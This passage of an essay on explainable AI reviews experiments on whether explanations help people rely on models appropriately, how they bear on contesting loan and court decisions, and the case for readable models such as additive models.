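The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula, which showed why the prediction was wrong, corrected it less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

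Two further experiments suggest why. When 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, those who were shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments had. When a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The researchers suspect that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms.

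These participants were amateurs, and a professional valuer might have noticed the bathrooms anyway. But the formula described the model completely and exactly, so the result can't be due to a bad approximation.

### When people and the model are equally good

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2020) chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, to avoid the problem of an AI that outperforms people. Participants either judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right. Each condition had about 100 participants, who earned more for correct answers.

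Some people worked alone, some saw the model's answer with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was either words that LIME had picked out or a phrase that a researcher had chosen by hand. For the LSAT, a researcher wrote short arguments based on a preparation book.

People working alone got 82% of the beer reviews right. People who also saw the model's answer and confidence score got 89% right, better than either people or the model alone. With LIME's explanation added, they got 88% right. No explanation, including the handwritten ones, significantly improved accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence score in any of the three tasks.

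Explanations had two opposite effects that don't show up in the averages. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, like the convincing explanations in the loan example. But on the book reviews, people who saw explanations did about 5% better when the model was wrong. Most people could spot the model's mistakes on the book reviews themselves, and the researchers think this may have taught participants to be wary.

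On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw explanations written by people called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores. But those who saw the explanations didn't make better decisions than those who saw only the scores.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and explanations from the AI made no significant difference to this result. Explanations may still help in some tasks, since the result is an average over many different kinds.

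### Clinicians and a biased model

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model that has learned a shortcut. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Six of the nine came with AI predictions, half of them from a deliberately biased model. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with explanations, which were highlighted X-rays, and 231 to see only the predictions.

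| AI help | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the 73% that clinicians reached without AI. Explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and that difference was not statistically significant.

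The explanations did reveal the problem. When one biased model treated old age as a sign of disease, the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that its explanations highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density. In the husky experiment, by contrast, nearly all the students noticed the snow. But the students were asked what the model was using, while the clinicians were diagnosing a patient. An explanation that helps an engineer audit a model may therefore not help a doctor who is using it.

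Surgeons gained little even from explanations of a model that wasn't biased. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They got 82.5% right on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when saliency maps were added, but the last increase was not significant. The surgeons saw the maps last, so any benefit from looking at the scans again would have raised their score with the maps.

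Self-reports of trust look more favourable. In one experiment covered by *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, a review of the medical literature, 70% of the pathologists said explanations had increased their trust. Four of the seven imaging studies in the review found that explanations went with higher trust. Jabbour and colleagues' results show why a hospital shouldn't be satisfied with higher reported trust.

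### Feeling that one understands

People may also misjudge what they have learned from an explanation. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, asked 200 people to predict how a program would classify the sentiment of texts. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt but not how well people predicted it. Making the program more random worsened people's predictions, but they didn't notice that it had become less predictable. Higher trust was also associated with worse predictions.

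The length of an explanation can also mislead people. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 participants became more confident in a language model's answers when its explanations were longer, but got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Fewer appeals against a court's AI

For a person affected by a decision, relying on a prediction can mean accepting the decision without contesting it. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, describes a study of 859 adults in the UK by researchers from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. Participants imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received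 no explanation.

Explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it reached this particular recommendation. The researchers found that explanations built trust mostly by making people feel that the court respected them.

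Whether a drop in appeals is good depends on what the rulings decide. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases and 100 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, 60% of the losers appeal, and with explanations 45% do, whether or not the ruling was wrong. The explanations then prevent 135 appeals against correct rulings, which saves people money and distress, but 55 wrong rulings go unchallenged instead of 40. That may be a good trade for parking fines, but it probably isn't for prison sentences.

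A court that explains its rulings shows people respect, which they deserve even if they lose. But respect is not evidence that a ruling was right, and the researchers report no comparison between sound and unsound rulings. Explanations would be clearly beneficial only if they discouraged appeals against sound rulings without discouraging appeals against unsound ones. The participants also only imagined losing, and people who actually face prison may be harder to reassure.

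Explaining the individual recommendation reduced people's intention to appeal only slightly more than explaining the AI in general did. So most of the effect may have come from receiving an explanation, regardless of what it said about the case.

### Explanations as a signal of competence

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a broader critique of the field, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that it is wrong to assume explanations help people trust a model to the right degree. In their view, people treat the presence of an explanation as a general sign that the AI is competent, without evaluating its content, and this can make them rely on the AI too much. They want experts to verify AI predictions instead, and designers to add steps that make users question a recommendation.

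Afroogh and colleagues present the claim about competence as an experimental finding, quoting a sentence from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). But that sentence comes from the paper's introduction and describes earlier research. The paper's own experiment couldn't show what the mere presence of explanations does, because everyone who got help from the AI could also see explanations.

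The claim may still be true. It fits the court study, and it fits the results on beer reviews and LSAT questions, where explanations made people agree with the model more often whether it was right or wrong. On the beer and book reviews, explanations written by humans also worked no better than LIME's, as one would expect if people ignored the content.

Other results fit poorly with the idea that any explanation signals competence. If it did, people who saw the house-price formula should have followed the model more closely on ordinary apartments, but they didn't. Their trouble with the unusual apartment looks more like distraction, since a simple warning nearly eliminated it. The book review results also went in the opposite direction from what this idea implies. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), an experiment on an AI assistant, 75.4% of the people who received a short rationale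 reported seeing it, but it had almost no effect on how intelligent they thought the assistant was. Perceived intelligence isn't the same as reliance, but a signal of competence should have affected how intelligent the assistant seemed.

### Explanations that are cheap to check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer another account of the disappointing results. They argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets someone verify the prediction, and that most explanations in past experiments didn't. For instance, highlighting the word "bitter" in a beer review doesn't prove that the reviewer disliked the beer, so people still have to read the review to check the prediction.

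*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* adds that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it. Its five experiments gave 731 participants mazes, in which they could check a proposed route by tracing it. People followed wrong advice less often when the explanation made checking much easier, or when they earned more for correct answers. On this view, people who ignore the content of an explanation may have decided that it isn't worth the effort.

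In a more recent study, *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players worked in teams with 16 AI systems in a quiz tournament. On some questions, the players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and chose a final answer.

One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The first AI reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The second answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. Anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can work out that the answer is element 7, nitrogen, but a player who relied on the confidence scores would have chosen carbon. In general, when the players and the AI disagreed, confidence was hardly better than chance at showing who was right.

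The players relied on the AI fairly well. They failed to adopt its correct answers in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and gave up correct answers because of it in 1.7%. When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, players abandoned their own wrong answers 12% more often. However, the researchers didn't assign explanations at random. Each system wrote its own, and a system that cites clues well may also be right more often or sound more persuasive. The players also trusted some superficial features, such as quotations, that didn't predict a correct answer.

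An explanation can help even when the AI is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studied people reading radiology reports. Participants who, like the AI, had made the wrong judgement shifted towards the right one after seeing the AI's explanation, which is the opposite of what the claim about competence predicts.

Fok and Weld don't expect such successes everywhere, because in most tasks no explanation makes the prediction easy to check. For example, a loan officer who reads that a missed payment lowered an applicant's score can check whether the payment was really hers, but not whether she will repay the loan. Fok and Weld therefore distinguish judging reliance by its outcome from judging it by its strategy. Judged by his strategy, the officer was right to follow the model if he had good reason to think it was better than he was at such cases,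 even if the borrower later defaults.

### Deciding first and checking afterwards

Buçinca and colleagues tried to make people engage with explanations. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

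These obstacles reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation straight away, although people still followed some wrong suggestions in cases they would have got right without AI. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a bank that chose its software by asking loan officers which version they liked could easily end up with one of the least effective at reducing overreliance. The obstacles helped people who enjoy mental effort more than those who don't.

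Professionals may benefit from similar timing. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight sleep specialists marked brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. They worked alone, with a black-box AI, or with a transparent version that showed which signals had contributed most to each detection. They received the AI's help either from the start or only later, when reviewing their own work.

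In the later review, the transparent version improved detection of individual disruptions by a median of about 30% over the black box. It also took more time, and most specialists preferred having help from the start, which was faster. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with few or no changes.

This is some of the best evidence in favour of explanations, because experts did their real job, but the study had few participants and two other weaknesses. The transparent version also displayed the AI's confidence and its decision threshold, so the benefit may not come from the explanations alone. The researchers also scored the specialists partly against the clinical standard used to train the AI, which favours specialists who agree with it.

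### Telling people about a model's limits

Another proposal is to tell people when a model is likely to fail. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of this idea. A representative sample of 418 UK adults judged 15 predictions about whether a skin lesion was melanoma. Everyone saw the same kind of display, with a melanoma score, a score for the prediction's reliability, and a saliency map.

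The groups received different introductions to the system. One saw no examples, and the others saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. One group that saw one of each also learned that slightly rotating or blurring a picture could greatly change the prediction. Participants then rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was, and the researchers compared these ratings with the model's actual performance.

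The warning helped a little at best. The researchers compared how well people's ratings matched the model's performance. People who received the warning differed from those who had seen no examples in only some of these comparisons. They mostly didn't differ from people who had seen examples without the warning, so the warning itself may not have caused the differences that did appear. A general trust questionnaire showed no effect after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, such as how readily people trust AI.

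The particular cases that people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well trust in the predictions matched performance, compared with about 3% for the introductions. People didn't get better at judging the model over the 15 cases. Most of them also seemed to give the same answer whether the question was about trust, trustworthiness or accuracy, so other studies that rely on such ratings may not be measuring trust separately either.

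The evidence that explanations help when they are easy to check is stronger than the evidence that disclosing a model's limits helps. However, Ventura and colleagues warned people about the model in general. A warning about a specific case, like the message about the unusual apartments, may work better because people know when to apply it.

### Experiments that could decide

Researchers could test the claim about competence against the claim about checking by giving one group real explanations, a second group sham explanations copied from other cases, and a third group none. If only the presence of an explanation matters, the sham explanations should make people follow the model about as often as the real ones do, whether it is right or wrong. If people check the content, only the real explanations should widen the gap between how often they follow correct predictions and how often they follow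 wrong ones. That gap should widen most when checking is easy, so the experiment should include both easy and hard checks.

Gor and colleagues' tournament could test whether citing clues in an AI's explanation helps people judge when to rely on its answer. The organisers would need to decide at random whether the explanation cites clues, while keeping the AI's answer and confidence the same. To test warnings about limits, researchers would need four groups: one given explanations, one given the warning, one given both and one given neither. Ventura and colleagues gave everyone explanations, so their study can't show whether a warning works better with an explanation than without one.

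Participants shouldn't all have to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, even though this is the easiest way to see whether the AI changed their minds. The meal and apartment experiments suggest that answering first makes people more careful, which could hide the effect of a signal. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring unaided performance in a separate group.

The number of errors is harder to get right. If a model is right 95% of the time, a participant who sees 20 cases will see about one mistake, which is too few to measure how well she catches them. If the researchers add more mistakes, she may become warier than she would be at work. They could instead use many more cases or participants. For example, a bank could have its loan officers reassess thousands of old applications whose outcomes it knows.

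## Can an explanation help someone challenge a decision?

A loan officer needs to know whether to rely on the model's next prediction, while an applicant the bank has already refused wants to know what she can do about the refusal.

Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people have a right to explanations because they need them to speak up for themselves. In Kafka's *The Trial*, the police arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge, and he is eventually executed. He can't prove his innocence, and he couldn't have avoided punishment by following the rules because nobody told him what they were.

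K. lacks what Vredenburgh calls "informed self-advocacy", which includes the ability to have a say in the rules, plan around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. People need these abilities most when they can't realistically avoid an institution, such as a court, a welfare office, or a lender in a society where people depend on credit. The argument also requires that nothing else would protect people as well as explanations do, and that providing explanations isn't too burdensome.

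A hint of wrongdoing may not be enough for someone to challenge a decision. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people with the same clue but no lawyer in the family would probably have done nothing with it.

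This argument is weaker support for explaining individual predictions than it first seems. Vredenburgh thinks that detailed, personal explanations of every decision would cost too much, and that people should normally get an outline of the rules, the reasons for them, and free expert help. An outline can be enough, as it was for an Australian algorithm for detecting welfare fraud that spread people's yearly income evenly across fortnights. If a seasonal worker earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six, the algorithm would have treated her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without an explanation of their own debt notice. However, Vredenburgh allows for more personal explanations where mistakes matter more, such as in loan applications.

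*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, even of a specific bureaucratic decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, report that some critics think the right would demand far more transparency than companies and public bodies now provide. This objection is weak for credit decisions, because American lenders have given reasons for refusals since the 1970s, and the German parliament expects its new disclosure rules for credit scores to cost the companies very little.

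### When a reason looks odd

An explanation can expose a mistake when the reason for a prediction looks wrong to someone who knows the subject. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, use the asthma rule and the snow behind the wolves as examples. In both cases, people recognised the feature, knew something about it, and could work out why the model might have relied on it.

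Many patterns are neither obviously right nor obviously wrong. If the pneumonia model had relied on a history of skin cancer, doctors would not have known whether to trust the pattern. Selbst and Barocas also discuss a finding that employees who install a web browser other than their computer's default stay longer in their jobs. Someone rejected because of her browser would think the reason absurd, but the pattern could be real. Machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns people would not have guessed.

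People are also good at inventing stories to fit whatever they are told. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas both remembered the snow example but disagreed about whether the wolves or the huskies had been in the snow, and each version had seemed convincing. An odd reason is therefore grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove an error. Selbst and Barocas argue that to judge whether a rule is justified, people also need records of how the developers built the model, including what they were trying to achieve and which alternatives they rejected.

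### Changing oneself or changing the decision

After the refusal, the applicant can seek recourse, which means accepting that the bank judged her correctly and changing her circumstances, perhaps by finding a job that pays €40,000. Or she can contest the decision by arguing that the bank was wrong and should reverse it.

Recourse and contesting a decision require different information. Recourse depends on features the applicant can change, such as her income. Huang and Grote note that the features she can't easily change, such as her sex or ethnic origin, are often the ones that matter for contesting. Learning that "If you had been a man, the bank would have approved the loan" doesn't help her get a loan, but it could be excellent evidence for a challenge. The bank also has less reason to help with a challenge than with recourse, because it may not want her to find a mistake.

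Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell hoped that counterfactuals would help people both contest a decision and learn what to change to get a different one. Selbst and Barocas think most of the value lies in the second use, known as recourse, and report that the three conceded that someone who contests a decision probably also needs to understand its logic. Selbst and Barocas add that recourse takes the decision as given and makes the applicant responsible for a bad outcome. An applicant shouldn't have to find a better job to make up for somebody else's missed payment that the bank recorded in her file.

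### What makes a refusal wrong?

To contest a loan refusal, the applicant has to show that it was wrong, and it can be wrong in more than one sense. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish two of these senses from the bank's actual decision. Let Y be 1 if she would repay the loan and 0 if she would not.

- **Normatively correct decision:** approve if Y = 1.
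- **Epistemically correct decision:** approve if P(Y = 1 | x) > τ.
- **Actual decision:** approve if p̂(x̃) > τ.

Here x stands for her true features and x̃ for the features in the bank's file, which may contain mistakes. P(Y = 1 | x) is the real probability that someone with her features repays, and p̂ is the model's estimate of that probability. The cut-off τ reflects how much risk the bank accepts.

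In the earlier example, the applicant scored 0.30 and the cut-off was 0.55. Suppose 40 out of every 100 people with her features would repay. The model's score is too low, but the actual repayment rate of 0.40 is still below the cut-off, so refusing all 100 is epistemically correct, though normatively incorrect for the 40 who would have repaid. If 70 would repay, all 100 refusals are epistemically incorrect, because the bank had decided to accept that level of risk.

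"Normative" here refers to the bank's own aim of lending to people who repay, not to morality in general. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this standard because most disputes never reach a court, and a bank can hardly reject its own principles when it negotiates with an applicant. The standard doesn't cover complaints that the bank's principles are themselves unfair.

### An error somewhere nearby

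Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German loan records. It rejected one applicant's request for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight, indicating that a larger request counted in favor of approval. The researchers had set no limit on the tree's growth, and it classified only 68% of the test cases correctly, compared with 73% for a tree at most three questions deep.

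The result suggests that something is wrong with the model, but not that the refusal was wrong. Two almost identical applications should normally get the same answer, so at least one of these decisions is probably a mistake. The counterfactual doesn't show whether the mistake is the refusal or the approval that the tree would have given to the larger loan.

LIME can prove even less. Suppose it shows that a higher income lowers the score of people like our applicant, when a higher income really makes them more likely to repay. The model has the direction of the effect wrong. But suppose also that everyone near her scores between 0.25 and 0.35, and that their real chances of repaying are between 0.30 and 0.40. Both ranges are below the cut-off of 0.55, so every refusal is still epistemically correct even though the estimates are wrong.

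Suppose an anchor shows that the model refuses nearly everyone who has a missed payment and earns less than €32,000, while the applicant believes that anyone whose savings exceed the loan should be approved. If her rule is correct and enough people near her fit both rules, the model must be refusing some of them wrongly. Freiesleben and colleagues again conclude only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case.

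This conclusion is too weak if the applicant has such savings herself, because the bank was then wrong to refuse *her* if the rule is correct. The person in Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample falls outside the common-sense rule. But even for an applicant who falls under it, the anchor adds nothing to her proof, because the rule and the refusal are enough. The argument will be about whether the rule is correct, since large debts might outweigh her savings.

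All three methods have this weakness even when they describe the model perfectly, because the applicant has to compare the model with the facts to show that a decision was wrong. The weakness is therefore separate from the limit that Günther and colleagues proved, which concerns how much an explanation reveals about the model.

### Evidence that can reverse a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they think can justify a reversal.

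The first is disagreement between equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers a network starts with, so the bank could easily have ended up with a different model that performed just as well. Suppose it trains 100 models in the same way, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve her. If she should get the loan, 60 of the models are wrong about her, and if she shouldn't, 40 are. Whatever the right answer is, at least 40% are wrong. In general,

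P(a randomly trained model is wrong about her) ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse

The split between the models shows that her result depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for a person to review her case but a weak reason to approve the loan outright. The refusal doesn't necessarily have a 40% chance of being wrong, because if refusal is the right answer, all 60 models that refuse her are right, including the bank's. Even if every model agreed, the decision could still be wrong, because models trained on the same misleading records can all make the same mistake.

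The second kind of evidence is wrong data. Suppose the missed payment in the applicant's file belongs to another person with the same name. With her income and no missed payment, the model gives her 0.65, so she would have got the loan. The bank can't defend the refusal without questioning the model it relies on. But not every mistake changes the result. If the file says she earns €30,000 when she really earns €32,000, correcting the figure raises her score only to 0.35. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data used about them and test a limited number of alternative values on the model.

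The third kind is a fact that the model never considered. The form may have asked only about the applicant's present salary, but she may have a signed contract for a much better-paid job that starts next month. Refusing her was reasonable given the form, but may not be once the bank knows about the contract. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. They also present a theorem that, when predictions are ideal, using more features does not increase the average number of wrong decisions.

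That theorem requires a cut-off of 0.5. Suppose 200 people look the same to the bank and 112 would repay. That is 56%, so a bank with a cut-off of 0.55 lends to all of them and makes 88 mistakes. An extra fact then divides them into two groups of 100, in which 54 and 58 would repay. The bank refuses the first group, making 54 mistakes, and lends to the second, making 42, for a total of 96. The total cost of the mistakes can't rise, however, if the cut-off correctly reflects how much worse a default is than a lost customer. The principle still holds, but a bank that uses more facts may turn away more people who would have repaid.

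The harder problem in practice is that the bank usually has no model that includes the new fact. The applicant therefore has to persuade somebody that the contract matters enough, and that person needs the authority to overrule the score.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR can be read as already giving people access to all this evidence. Their case is good for wrong data, since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires a company to explain which personal data it used. It is also good for new facts, since people subject to automated decisions can generally give their point of view. Their case is more speculative for rival models, because it depends on a broad reading of "explanation" and on a recital about minimising errors. The bank would also have to train many extra models that all met the same fairness standards.

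### Which faults can a counterfactual reveal?

Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about using counterfactuals to contest decisions, but they set a lower standard. They ask whether a counterfactual shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify reversing the decision. Huang and Grote also include discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out.

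They discuss several kinds of fault, which might look like this in the case of a refused loan:

| Fault | A counterfactual that could reveal it | What else the applicant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden ground | "If you had been a man, the bank would have approved the loan" | Little or nothing, if the law forbids using sex |
| A pattern that doesn't fit her | "If you hadn't moved house three times, the bank would have approved the loan" | Proof that she moved because the army posted her elsewhere |
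| Wrong data | "If your debts had been below 35% of your income, the bank would have approved the loan" | Her own records, showing that they were 30% |

Counterfactuals work best for challenging decisions based on forbidden grounds, such as sex. If an applicant would have been approved as a man, with everything else the same, she can object that her sex made the difference. Huang and Grote argue that this objection holds even if a smaller change, such as slightly more income, would also have led to approval.

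But a counterfactual reveals discrimination only if someone tests the right one. A model might reject a black woman and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Checking every combination of changes takes 7 counterfactuals for three features with two possible values each, and 1,023 for ten. A lender can also leave sex and race out of the model and still discriminate through a proxy such as a postcode, in which case changing the applicant's sex or race in a counterfactual won't change the score.

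It is harder to recognise when a pattern doesn't fit someone. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that a man is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegans often get too little iron, but he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron. He can use the counterfactual to argue that the prediction is probably wrong, but only if he knows how diet, iron and fatigue are connected.

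Wrong data is the simplest fault, and counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find it. The applicant will notice that the bank's record of her debts is wrong only if the bank happens to give her the counterfactual about debts. The bank could instead send her the whole file and ask her to check it.

The lender may choose counterfactuals that suit its own interests, so Huang and Grote want people to be able to ask their own questions. An applicant could enter a different sex, a corrected debt or a shorter list of addresses and see whether the decision changes. The number of questions would have to be limited, since someone who could ask thousands might reconstruct the model or infer private information. Many people would also need a caseworker's help to decide what to ask. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar testing for finding wrong data, so the two papers disagree less about the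 remedy than about what to call a successful challenge.

A local explanation can therefore help without proving anything. If the bank tells the applicant that a missed payment was the main reason, she knows which record to check first. If the missed payment turns out to be someone else's, the false record justifies reversing the decision, but she might never have looked for it without the explanation. This only works if the explanation is faithful, because one that wrongly named her income would send her to check the wrong record. She also needs an appeals process. Vredenburgh notes that an explanation can't overturn a decision without one, and that people need to know whether they should appeal for the process to be of any use to them.

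### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

Even if the applicant's file is correct and the model used no forbidden features, she can ask why one missed payment should justify denying her the loan. Górski argues that the law should require the bank to answer this question, and that a technical explanation doesn't answer it.

Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and the reasons that support it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them. If she consults an expert witness, she can't justify her ruling just by saying that the expert decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet a similar standard.

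Some evidence suggests that technical explanations suit lawyers badly. Górski reports that researchers showed lawyers texts in which an AI had marked the passages that mattered most to its classification, and the lawyers struggled to make sense of the markings. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), which examines what legal scholars expect from explanation methods, treats comprehensibility as a legal condition for a valid explanation and as something people need before they can use their other rights. Sovrano and colleagues also accept that legal explanations may include more than causes.

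Górski is right that an applicant can argue with a reason more easily than with a list of weights. But a justification can be convincing and still have nothing to do with the decision. The bank could write that her income was too low for the loan when the deciding factor was her postcode. Górski would let the model's inner workings stay hidden, which makes this hard to detect. Such a mismatch matters less with a judge, because a higher court can check whether the stated reasons support the ruling, whatever the judge was thinking. But a bank uses the same model on thousands of people, and if the stated reason is false, others with the same income may be getting loans because they live elsewhere.

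Someone with access to the model could check the reason given for a decision. If a bank says it refused an applicant because of her income, a reviewer can enter a higher income and leave everything else unchanged. If the score stays the same, the bank needs to give a different reason.

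## Could a model that people can read replace the black box?

If the refused applicant could read the bank's model, she wouldn't need a reviewer to find out whether her income was the real reason. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read. Leonelli's *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) summarises Rudin's complaint that explanations added afterwards are unstable, often unfaithful, and don't guarantee accountability.

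### An explanation that matched everywhere

Suppose the bank explains its network with a simple model that imitates it. If the two agree on every possible applicant, the bank can use the simple model instead of the network. If they agree on only 90% of applicants, the explanation is wrong for one in ten, and an applicant can't tell whether she is one of them. Rudin concludes that the explanation is either unreliable or makes the black box unnecessary.

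This objection works better against global explanations than against local ones, which only have to be right about one case. The Shapley values of −0.225 and −0.275 account exactly for the difference between the applicant's score and the reference applicant's. The bank couldn't use them to score anyone else, so it would still need its network. But the applicant would have to trust that the bank had calculated them properly and chosen a sensible reference applicant.

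Rudin also claims that black boxes are often little or no more accurate than readable models when the features are meaningful facts, such as age or income. One of her examples is a list of three rules that does the same task as COMPAS. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. Readers can see that it treats young men differently from young women, whereas Loomis couldn't find out how COMPAS had used his gender.

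### Scorecards and additive models

A scorecard gives points for each feature and adds them up. A generalised additive model does the same with curves:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Here b is a starting value, x₁ to xₘ are the features, and each f is a curve that the software learns from past cases. If the model predicts a probability, a fixed formula converts the sum into that probability. The curve for income might rise steeply up to €40,000 and then flatten. An applicant can see how her income affected her score by reading a single point off that curve, and that value doesn't depend on her other features.

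An additive model can't represent the extra penalty in the loan example, where a low income lowered the score more if the applicant had also missed a payment. The best additive approximation of the four scores in that example starts at 0.8375 and subtracts 0.225 for the lower income and 0.275 for the missed payment.

| Income | Missed payment | Network's score | Additive model's score | Decision by both (cut-off 0.55) |
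|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant's | None | 0.80 | 0.8375 | Approve |
| Real applicant's | None | 0.65 | 0.6125 | Approve |
| Reference applicant's | One | 0.60 | 0.5625 | Approve |
| Real applicant's | One | 0.30 | 0.3375 | Refuse |

Each of the additive model's scores differs from the network's by 0.0375, but the two models make the same four decisions. With a cut-off of 0.58, the additive model would have refused the third person, whom the network would still have approved. If the combination of the two features matters, engineers can add a term f₁₂(x₁, x₂) for it and display it as a coloured grid. People can read a few such grids, but a model with hundreds of them would be another black box.

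### Many models that are about equally good

Rudin's reason for expecting a readable model to keep up with a deep network begins with an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who named it after *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Very different models often fit the same data about equally well. If F is a family of models and ε is the loss of accuracy that the bank will accept, the acceptable models are

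R(ε) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε }

Rudin argues that if a large set of models predict about equally well, the set probably contains one that people can read. This is a reasonable assumption, but it may not hold for a particular dataset, and someone still has to find the model.

A readable model seems more likely to match a black box's accuracy when outcomes depend partly on chance. Semenova and colleagues argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) that noisy data tend to enlarge the set of models that predict about equally well, and a larger set is more likely to include a readable one. Loan data are noisy in this sense, because some borrowers default after a divorce or a lost job that nobody could have predicted from the application.

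### How much accuracy does readability cost?

In the pneumonia project of the 1990s, neural networks were much more accurate than logistic regression, which is easier to read but in its basic form fits only a straight line to each feature. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues used readable additive models and found the asthma pattern again, this time with almost no loss of accuracy. They also predicted which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days.

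| Model | Readable? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes, with few features | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes, with few features | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Mostly | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairwise interactions did best on the pneumonia data and almost matched the best model on the readmission data. The readmission data had thousands of features, though, so nobody could have read the whole model fitted to it.

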